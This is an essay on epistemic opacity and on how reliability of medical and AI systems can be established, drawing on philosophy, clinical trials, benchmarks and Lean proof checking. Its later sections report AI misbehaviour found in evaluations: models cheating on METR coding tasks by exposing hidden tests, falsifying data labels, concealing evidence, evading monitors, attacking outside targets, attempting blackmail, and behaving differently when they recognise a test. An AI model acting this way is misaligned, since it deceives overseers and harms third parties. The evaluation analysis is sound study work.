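Discussions usually start from the definition of epistemic opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to accept the result. It is essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could never know them all. A program protected as a trade secret is opaque to its users, but not essentially, because they could learn how it works if the secret leaked. A simulation with billions of steps is essentially opaque to everyone, because no person or group could work through them all.

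Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds this definition too narrow. He considers a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise, so one method can be more opaque than another.

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by Creel, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm, the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and data involved. Engineers can trace every activation in a small neural network and still not know what rule it has learned, so Creel concludes that such networks lack functional transparency. The researchers who traced Haiku's addition were trying to provide functional transparency, and its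 absence matters most in the argument about reliability.

Creel opposes treating opaque systems as mere instruments, partly because transparency helps people find faults. She gives an example from cosmology, where two standard software packages contained coding errors that nobody had noticed. But scientists found those errors by comparing the two packages' results, which does not require understanding either package first.

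### London's argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors can trust a machine learning system without being able to interpret it. Ratti and Graves (2022), in *Explainable machine learning practices*, note that for London this trust depends on strict empirical tests.

London traces the demand for explanations to experts such as structural engineers, who can say why a bridge will stand because they know the relevant causes almost completely. People have come to expect the same of other experts, but he argues that medicine often cannot meet this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

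He also argues that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less extensive operations for breast cancer because they thought that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

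London infers that in fields where people know little about the causes at work, careful tests of results are better evidence than a theory of why something should work. He also argues that if a hospital chooses a less accurate system because its staff can understand it, more patients will have undiagnosed illnesses or undergo unnecessary tests. He concludes that accuracy should outrank explanation in such fields.

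The conclusion holds only under certain conditions. Regulators should approve a system only for specified tasks, much as they approve a drug for specified medical conditions. Developers should test the system on data from varied settings and compare it with existing care in trials, and hospitals should keep checking it after they adopt it. A general-purpose chatbot meets these requirements for few of its uses.

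### How far the comparison with lithium goes

Lithium supports London's main point. A psychiatrist who prescribes it on the evidence of trials is acting reasonably, and she would not help her patients by choosing a less effective drug with a better-understood mechanism. A diagnostic system is in one respect easier to test than a drug, because researchers can run it on thousands of old records without endangering anyone.

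But psychiatrists know more about lithium than the trial results. They know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so it can build up to a dangerous level in a patient with kidney disease or severe dehydration. They also measure its level in the blood. They can therefore identify patients to whom the trial results may not apply, even though nobody is sure how the drug steadies mood. Users of an opaque classifier may have no comparable knowledge of when it is likely to fail.

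Lithium also stays the same, whereas a developer can retrain a model and sell it under the same name. Patients differ in how they respond to a drug, but their shared biology limits how much. A neural network's output can change sharply after a small and apparently irrelevant change in its input. A model therefore needs more testing than a drug to justify the same confidence, and new tests after each retraining, but these differences don't make an explanation necessary.

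### Evidence of reliability without transparency

London's argument leaves open what counts as evidence that a system is reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018) had addressed this for computer simulations with a view called computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* On this view, people are justified in believing a system's results if they come from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma's example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in believing a dose is right because the system is reliable, even if they can't follow the calculation.

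The formal definition compares such a process with one that has merely been lucky:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier results right by luck)

The inequality alone demands very little. If lucky guessing would be right half the time, a process that was right 51 per cent of the time would satisfy it. Most of the work therefore falls to the indicators that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek give four:

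- verification and validation, which compare results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of a model or some accident of how people built it
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses of similar methods
- the judgement of experts

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, restates the view for machine learning. He adds that a reliable system must tend to give true results across "an appropriate range of cases", as well as have a good record. He now sorts the indicators of reliability into three types: technical performance, use of scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by the relevant communities.

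Durán's main example is a system that seems to pass on technical performance but fails his other criteria. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It achieved an AUROC of 0.954, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Durán treats this figure as the share of faces classified correctly, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still calls the system unreliable, because crime depends on laws and social conditions and no accepted theory connects it to the shape of a face.

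Scrutiny by others matters too. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help. The system, which drew on published research and known relations between genes, diseases and drugs, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib. Another scientist then warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against viruses, especially in people with immune deficiencies. The researchers largely accepted the warning, and later laboratory tests supported their main claim. Durán sees this exchange as part of establishing how far anyone could rely on the system.

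The face example shows that computational reliabilism requires much more than accuracy, but it also puts Durán somewhat at odds with London. Durán counts agreement with accepted theory as evidence of reliability, while London warns that accepted theories have misled doctors. A system that found a real pattern unknown to medicine might look unreliable by Durán's standard until researchers confirmed the pattern independently. Durán allows for this by accepting later assessment of a result, such as a clinical trial, in place of theory built into the system. He does not say how to weigh conflicting indicators and admits that this problem remains open.

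Rare errors are another difficulty. A dosing system that was right 9,999 times in 10,000 would be reliable in the sense of being right most of the time, even if its one error killed a patient. Durán credits Humphreys with pointing out that errors too few to affect the statistics can be serious enough to undermine reliability.

### Whether an explanatory model only moves the question

A common way to explain an opaque system is to build a second, simpler model of it. LIME, for example, approximates a classifier's behaviour near one case, and might list "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for a diagnosis of flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. Durán and Jongsma argue that this only moves the problem to the second model. A doctor who sees the simpler model's output may come to believe that it shows how the original system works, but the simpler model could leave out important variables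 or group cases misleadingly. To be justified in believing its output, she would apparently need to know how the simpler model works.

This is a good reason not to trust an explanation just because it looks clear. A language model's account of its own reasoning has the same weakness, since it comes from a process as opaque as the one it describes. But the argument proves less than Durán and Jongsma suggest. If tests of reliability can justify trusting A, they can also justify trusting P without an explanation of P. Researchers can test P by changing the input, or by changing A's activations as Lindsey and colleagues did with Haiku, and checking whether A responds as P predicts. Even an imperfect P can then be useful evidence about A.

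Durán and Jongsma partly accept this. They present computational reliabilism as not requiring transparency, but they propose adding transparency to the list of indicators. They even call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The argument about A and P does not apply if A is simple enough to need no P. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urges developers to build such simple models wherever decisions have serious consequences. She counts a short list of rules or a points score as interpretable because a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. Rudin is as critical of added explanations as Durán and Jongsma are. She thinks these explanations are likely to perpetuate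 bad practice and could do catastrophic harm.

A simplified explanation of a model has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, people could use it instead. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it misdescribes the model in the other 10 per cent, and a user may not be able to tell which cases those are.

London's argument assumes that hospitals have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial, disputes this, saying that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable alternative. Machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where an occasional error does little harm. The tutorial also warns that black boxes can lead to bad mistakes, and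 gives an example from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US environmental agency's air quality index with a proprietary model from an outside company.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites four studies that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and measures of explainability. London's premise about harm gives a reason to prefer an opaque model only where the best interpretable model performs worse. Durán and Jongsma reply that insisting on interpretable algorithms may defeat the purpose of using AI, but whether it does depends on the task. Developers may be able to combine a few dozen measurements from a patient's record into a points score. But no list of rules that a person can follow does what a large language model does, so following Rudin's advice there would mean using something other than a language model.

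### Reliable for which cases

A system may be highly reliable for one group of cases and poor for another, and any single case belongs to many groups. Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans from one hospital and gets 950 right. Of these scans, 900 came from a new scanner and 100 from an old one:

| | Scans | Read correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| Old scanner | 100 | 77 | 77% |
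| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

For a patient whose scan came from the old machine, 77 per cent is a better guide than 95. But she may also be over 70 and have a metal implant, and the system's accuracy may differ for each of these groups and for people who belong to several. To choose the right group, a doctor needs to know which differences between patients affect the system's answers, and knowing that is partly knowing how the system works. According to this objection, reliability cannot replace understanding, because nobody can say what a system is reliable for without understanding it to some extent.

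Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity matters in medicine partly because it can undermine efforts to ensure that a model works beyond the cases used to develop it. He compares reliabilism with models that are interpretable by design and considers the latter more promising.

Comparing a system's predictions with past outcomes can mislead. A system for predicting deaths from pneumonia, which Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was correct for past patients, because hospitals had sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. But a hospital that used the score to decide who could safely go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma.

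London replies that the system was accurate for predicting deaths under existing care, and that regulators should approve it only for that. This deals with the case once someone has noticed that the two questions differ. But testing the system on more past patients would have confirmed its low scores for patients with asthma. To see the danger, someone had to know either about these scores or that these patients had received different care.

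Durán acknowledges that a system may be reliable only locally. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments with apparent success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' best judgement. The mismatch does not prove that the system was wrong, and journalists have reported that IBM exaggerated its success. Durán refers to "an appropriate range of cases" but does not say how to find that range.

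The best reply to the objection is that people can learn a lot about a system's limits without seeing inside it. Doctors have the same problem with drugs, since their patients often differ from those in the trials, and they manage by testing further groups. Ratti and Graves propose that regulators require developers to explain how they built and trained a system, including the reasons for their technical choices. The training records could show that patients with asthma had received special care, even if the network remained opaque. This reply weakens the objection considerably, but it works only for differences that somebody thought to record or test, and anyone who makes it must accept that test scores need support from some other knowledge of the system.

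### From believing a result to acting on it

Durán and Jongsma themselves hold that a justified belief in a result does not justify acting on it. In their example, a reliable algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups accept the result and put safety first, but they disagree about which risk to take. A full explanation of how the algorithm works would not settle that disagreement.

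Some objections to medical algorithms are not about opacity. If a system ranks treatments by years of life gained and offers only the top one, a patient who cares more about avoiding pain has reason to complain. Durán and Jongsma argue that her complaint is about the lack of choice, and that a list of suitable treatments with their risks would resolve it even if the ranking process stayed opaque.

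Critics also worry that nobody can hold a doctor responsible for a result she cannot explain. Durán and Jongsma respond that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully understanding them. The doctor is in a similar position in both cases, but the engineers who design a scanner know how it turns signals into an image, so a hospital can ask them about a strange result. The developers of a neural network may be no better able than the doctor to explain one.

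Buijsman objects that even if results are all that matter, an accurate system may not lead to good decisions when a person makes the final choice. In one experiment he describes, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate. When the advice contradicted their first answer, they kept that answer 72 per cent of the time. People can also rely on a system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

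These results are a reason not to assume that an accurate component will lead to good decisions. London partly anticipates this problem, since he wants trials to measure what happens to patients as well as how often the system is right. The results also do not show that explanations would help. Buijsman accepts that the explanations available today usually fall short, and recommends using opaque systems in roles where a person can justify the final decision without referring to the system.

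In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma answer several published commentaries on the merits of their view as an alternative to transparency, whether it is enough for trust, and doctors' responsibilities. They attribute some of their critics' reservations to "a practice too deeply rooted in transparency". That may be why some people find reliabilism unsatisfying, but a critic who no longer expects transparency can still ask which cases a system is reliable for. Their earlier concession is a stronger defence. They claim only that reliability justifies belief, so objections about values and choice leave their main thesis intact.

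### Whether machines face a double standard

Human experts are opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses relies on associations she can't fully state, and her later account of her reasons may be wrong, as studies of human self-knowledge suggest. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) reject two assumptions behind much of the demand for transparency. One is that medical AI must meet a higher standard than human decision-makers. The other is that people can effectively inspect human decisions.

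In 2022, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard, under which people may ask more of algorithms than of humans. One reason to accept this is that people know roughly how other people fail. Colleagues know to double-check a tired doctor's work, for example, but machines make errors that few would anticipate. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software slowed cars on the motorway because it mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. A fault in a widely used model can affect many more patients at once than one doctor's blind spot does. It is also reasonable to ask for more when more is available, and developers can rerun a model's decision with only one fact changed, which nobody can do with a doctor's.

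Asking for more than reliability is not always wise. If only a less accurate system can meet the higher standard, the result will be more missed diagnoses. And if regulators merely require an explanation, a language model can easily supply one that is as fluent and wrong as Haiku's account of carrying the 1. A requirement to show when a system fails would be harder for developers to satisfy with words alone.

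Part of the dispute disappears if doctors and machines are both judged by how well people know their limits. Machines would need more evidence to meet this standard, because hospitals already know from long experience a good deal about the mistakes doctors make, but have to learn this afresh for each new model.

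## What tests of performance can and cannot establish

The most direct way to learn how well a system works is to randomly assign people to the system or the usual service and compare the results. London's argument for opaque medical systems relies on trials of this kind. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, tested software that helps radiologists read mammograms.

### A randomised trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists usually read each examination. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial neural network that scores each examination from 1 to 10. In the Transpara group, two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest. The software also helped them spot possible cancers.

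*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The researchers had decided in advance that the new method would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher than the old method's. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the new method passed narrowly. The interval includes 1, so the trial does not show that the software reduces interval cancers.

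Screening with the software caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and both methods cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, adds that the software cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

A screening programme like Sweden's can adopt this method based on these results, although the trial does not show how the network reads an image. Interval cancers are especially good evidence because they are discovered regardless of how the software or the radiologists judged the image. But a radiologist read every examination in the trial, so the results do not support using the network alone.

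MASAI also tested only one version of the software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for version 1.7. The newer version may well be better, but the score determines how many radiologists look at an examination, so a hospital that installs version 2.1 is using a procedure that MASAI did not test.

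### What a clean record is worth

MASAI could compare events that happen once or twice per 1,000 women because it included more than 100,000 of them. Some errors are so rare, or so serious, that testers hope to see none at all. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The probability that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent:

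(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. A system with that failure rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses, but it would still pass all 3,000 trials one time in 20. Testers would need three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

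The rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of later use. A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how easily this assumption can fail. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, in which it could falsify data labels. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, so the rule gives an upper bound of 0.015 per cent on the rate of falsification. Only the prompt was then changed, to one without that explanation, and Astra falsified labels 17 times in 10,000 runs. That rate, 0.17 per cent, is 11 times the bound.

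The trials must also be independent. If testers produce 3,000 questions by rewording 30, a model that handles one version will probably handle the others, so the evidence may be closer to 30 trials, for which the bound is about 10 per cent. Updating the system or using a scoring method that misses some failures can also invalidate the bound. Some users also look for inputs that make the system fail. When the testing company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that Astra had to process, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5 per cent of scenarios.

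### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

A model can pass a fair test on past cases and still be dangerous if it has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answers in the available data but gives bad guidance where people intend to use the model. A well-known example is a pneumonia model that might have led hospitals to send patients with asthma home. Rich Caruana has described how his team discovered the problem.

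In the mid-1990s, the team wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each patient. The team was also testing a less accurate program that learned readable rules. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, this program learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

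The team showed the rule to its doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk factor. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real, and attributed it to asthma patients noticing breathing trouble early and receiving intensive care.

The team never showed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers risk, but reasonably inferred it because the networks had learned from the same data as a model that had learned this. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the team knew several ways to correct a network's treatment of asthma, but worried that it might have learned similar patterns they didn't know about, for example about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk but let them correct this by changing one weight.

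Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a newer kind of readable model:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is a transformed version of the predicted risk. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature of the patient, such as age, raises or lowers that risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Doctors can look at every curve and redraw any that seem dangerous. The model had an AUROC of 0.858 on the second of the original datasets, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843. Its curves showed the asthma pattern again, and also that chest pain and heart disease seemed to lower risk, probably for similar reasons. The rule-learning program had not found the chest pain or heart disease patterns, so reading its rules had revealed only part of the problem.

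Testing on more past patients would not have revealed the danger, because the 4,352 test cases came from the same data as the 9,847 used for training, and none of the 46 recorded features described the patient's treatment. A randomised trial of the model's advice could have revealed it, but only by sending home some patients with asthma.

A counterfactual test could have revealed the asthma pattern safely. The team could have taken patients' records, changed only the entry for asthma, and run the neural network again. If the network had learned the pattern, its predicted risk would have fallen, and the doctors could have objected just as they did to the rule. With 46 features, the team could have tested every one. Testing every pair would have been harder, since there are 1,035, and somebody would still have had to recognise which results were medically wrong. The team needed to find out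 what the predictions depended on, which a score on past patients could not show, but it did not strictly need a readable model to do so.

Caruana adds that an insurer estimating what its customers will cost should use the asthma pattern, because those customers will receive the usual care. The model's test score would be the same for the insurer and the hospital.

### Scores that depend on how the model got there

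Deciding what counts as a success can be difficult for a model that writes software, whereas a test on past patients has clear right answers. METR measures such models by their 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it estimates a model can complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a person two hours, however long the model runs. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

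In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to check its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on what METR did with these runs:

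| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as METR normally does | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting these runs as failures may underrate Sol, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting them as successes overrates it for real jobs with no hidden answer to copy. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It had to examine what the model did to tell these runs from honest ones, because a copied answer can produce the same result as an honest solution.

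Sometimes the benchmark itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each taken from a real bug already fixed in open-source software. A model solves a problem if its repair passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, even though three experts had reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release.

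Many of these tests rejected correct work. One required a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the problem description. Another checked for fixes to three separate faults when the description covered only one. The 59.4 per cent comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If none of those could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

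Models had also been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original repairs, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case it recalled in its chain of thought when the software's developers had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required. Because faulty tests lower a model's score and remembered answers raise it, the total could look plausible while measuring neither skill nor memory well. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for faults too.

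### Models that recognise a test

The mammography software cannot tell a trial from ordinary screening, but a language model may detect signs of a test in its input, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. If it then behaves differently, a good test result may not carry over to ordinary use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use when asked. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether somebody needed the output for a real task. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The real conversations came from public sources and may differ from a company's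 private traffic, so the figures are approximate. They also measure only what models can do when asked, and a model that can spot a test may never consider the question unprompted.

Some models consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. When Apollo tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1 per cent of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7 per cent at the high setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

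A model's written reasoning probably misses some cases in which it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's analysis of the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, which suggested that the model considered it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. In individual turns, signs of awareness appeared only in the activations about six times as often as awareness appeared in the text.

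It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic inhibited the activations linked to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and found that this modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail after a similar intervention, which also suggests that recognition affects behaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. Anthropic also reported only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8.

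Even a modest tendency to behave better in tests can distort their results. Suppose a model cuts corners on 1 per cent of the tasks it thinks are real and on none it thinks are tests, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Testers will see a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the rate in use. Running more tests of the same kind will only measure the 0.1 per cent more precisely. The rule of three has the same limit, because it bounds the failure rate only in situations like the test, and the model treats tests it recognises differently from ordinary use.

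The distortion can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment, and in some runs Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise. It often considered that the environment might be fake, so it might not have attacked real targets. But the institute points out that in real incidents, other models have taken unauthorised actions after wrongly calling parts of their environment simulated.

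### Evidence from use

By varying a test, testers can recover some of the information lost when an AI system recognizes that it is being tested. In the same exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left open whether it could use the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled this out. A developer can learn from that difference which conditions affect the system's behavior, even if neither figure predicts the rate of attacks in real use.

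Developers can also make tests out of real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had already given to AI agents, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last turn with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063 per cent) and Sol 73 times (0.135 per cent). Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these runs, far less than in Apollo's invented scenarios. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. The monitor raised no flags at its highest level of severity, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 55 in a million for the rate of such behaviour. That bound holds only for coding tasks like these, and only if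 the monitor would have recognised the behaviour.

A staged release gathers evidence from actual use. OpenAI required Astra to pass a set of alignment tests, then limited its internal use before making it more widely available within the company. Monitors read the model's actions and chain of thought and alert people who can stop it. A hospital can do something similar by introducing software at one site first and counting interval cancers. A staged release largely avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but it finds failures only after they have happened. This is acceptable when the failure is a clumsy code change that somebody can reverse, but much less so when it kills a patient.

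Monitoring also depends on failures being visible. METR found some reassurance in the fact that OpenAI's monitors had caught Sol's misbehaviour, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. It warned that a later model with a cleaner record could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection, and that ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out. About ten weeks later, OpenAI released Astra, which had about half as many serious flags as Sol but was also less likely to reveal misconduct in its chain of thought. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign of a broader plan behind the behaviour it flagged, and its other tests suggest that Astra does respect restrictions more often. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model's chain of thought reveals less.

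## Accepting an answer because it can be checked

Suppose a chatbot factors 1,000,036,000,099 into 1,000,003 × 1,000,033. Someone who tried dividing by each prime number in turn would find these factors on the 78,499th attempt, but checking them takes one multiplication. That multiplication settles whether this particular answer is right, which statistical evidence of reliability cannot do, so the user does not need to know how the model found the factors or how often it gets such questions right. Even a model that was wrong 999 times in 1,000 could be useful, because the user could check each answer and discard the wrong ones.

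However, a check confirms only what it tests. Multiplying the two numbers shows that they are factors, but not that they are prime, and if the model says that a number has no factors, there is nothing to multiply. Most open questions in mathematics are also harder to check, since they ask for a proof that something holds in every case. For centuries the only way to check a proof was to read it, and readers miss things. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood pointed out the gap in it.

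### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Spelled out, it becomes:

if m = a + a for some a, and n = b + b for some b, then m + n = c + c for some c

A proof has to supply *c*. The writer offers a + b, which leaves an equation to prove:

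(a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b)

A small program called the kernel checks that every step from the left side of the equation to the right follows from a rule or an earlier theorem, such as the law that numbers can be added in any order. The earlier theorems passed the same check, so the whole proof rests on a few axioms. If the writer had offered a × b instead, the equation would be false for most numbers, and no series of permitted steps would prove it. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, or on whether the writer understood it.

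Cook (2026) says in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing proofs in this form was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. AI systems now do much of it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had settled a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Writing and checking the Lean version of the proof took a further 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

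### What the kernel leaves to people

Some faults in a claimed proof are easy to expose by running it. In a Lean forum post, Rute (2025) mentions files that do not compile, files that change the theorem's statement, and files that assume extra axioms. A writer can also skip a step with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean reports.

It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 comes out as 0, and the formula m − n + n = m is false when m is 2 and n is 3. A theorem about an advanced subject may depend on hundreds of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can turn it into a different, perhaps trivial, theorem. In a January 2026 forum discussion of one person's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Skrivan thought that the formal statement the claim relied on was wrong (Vergo and Skrivan, 2026).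 *AIProver* (2026) describes a system that translates research papers into Lean. Its model is instructed to compare the two versions clause by clause, with a warning that mismatches "all survive the compiler".

People therefore still have to read the statement. For *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all the Lean code. The team and one of the mathematicians behind the original theorem then read the main statement and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's basic terms. This takes expertise, but usually far less time than reading the proof. An unexpectedly simple proof is a warning sign that takes less work to check. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used an AI system to audit its statements, and the system was told that such a proof would suggest that somebody had written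 the statement down wrongly.

The kernel could also have a bug, but it is small enough for experts to inspect. Independent checkers can rerun the same proofs, so a false theorem would have to get past them too. The risk is greater when an AI system searches for anything the checker will accept, because it can find flaws in the checker as well as proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited similar flaws in METR's programming tests.

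### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

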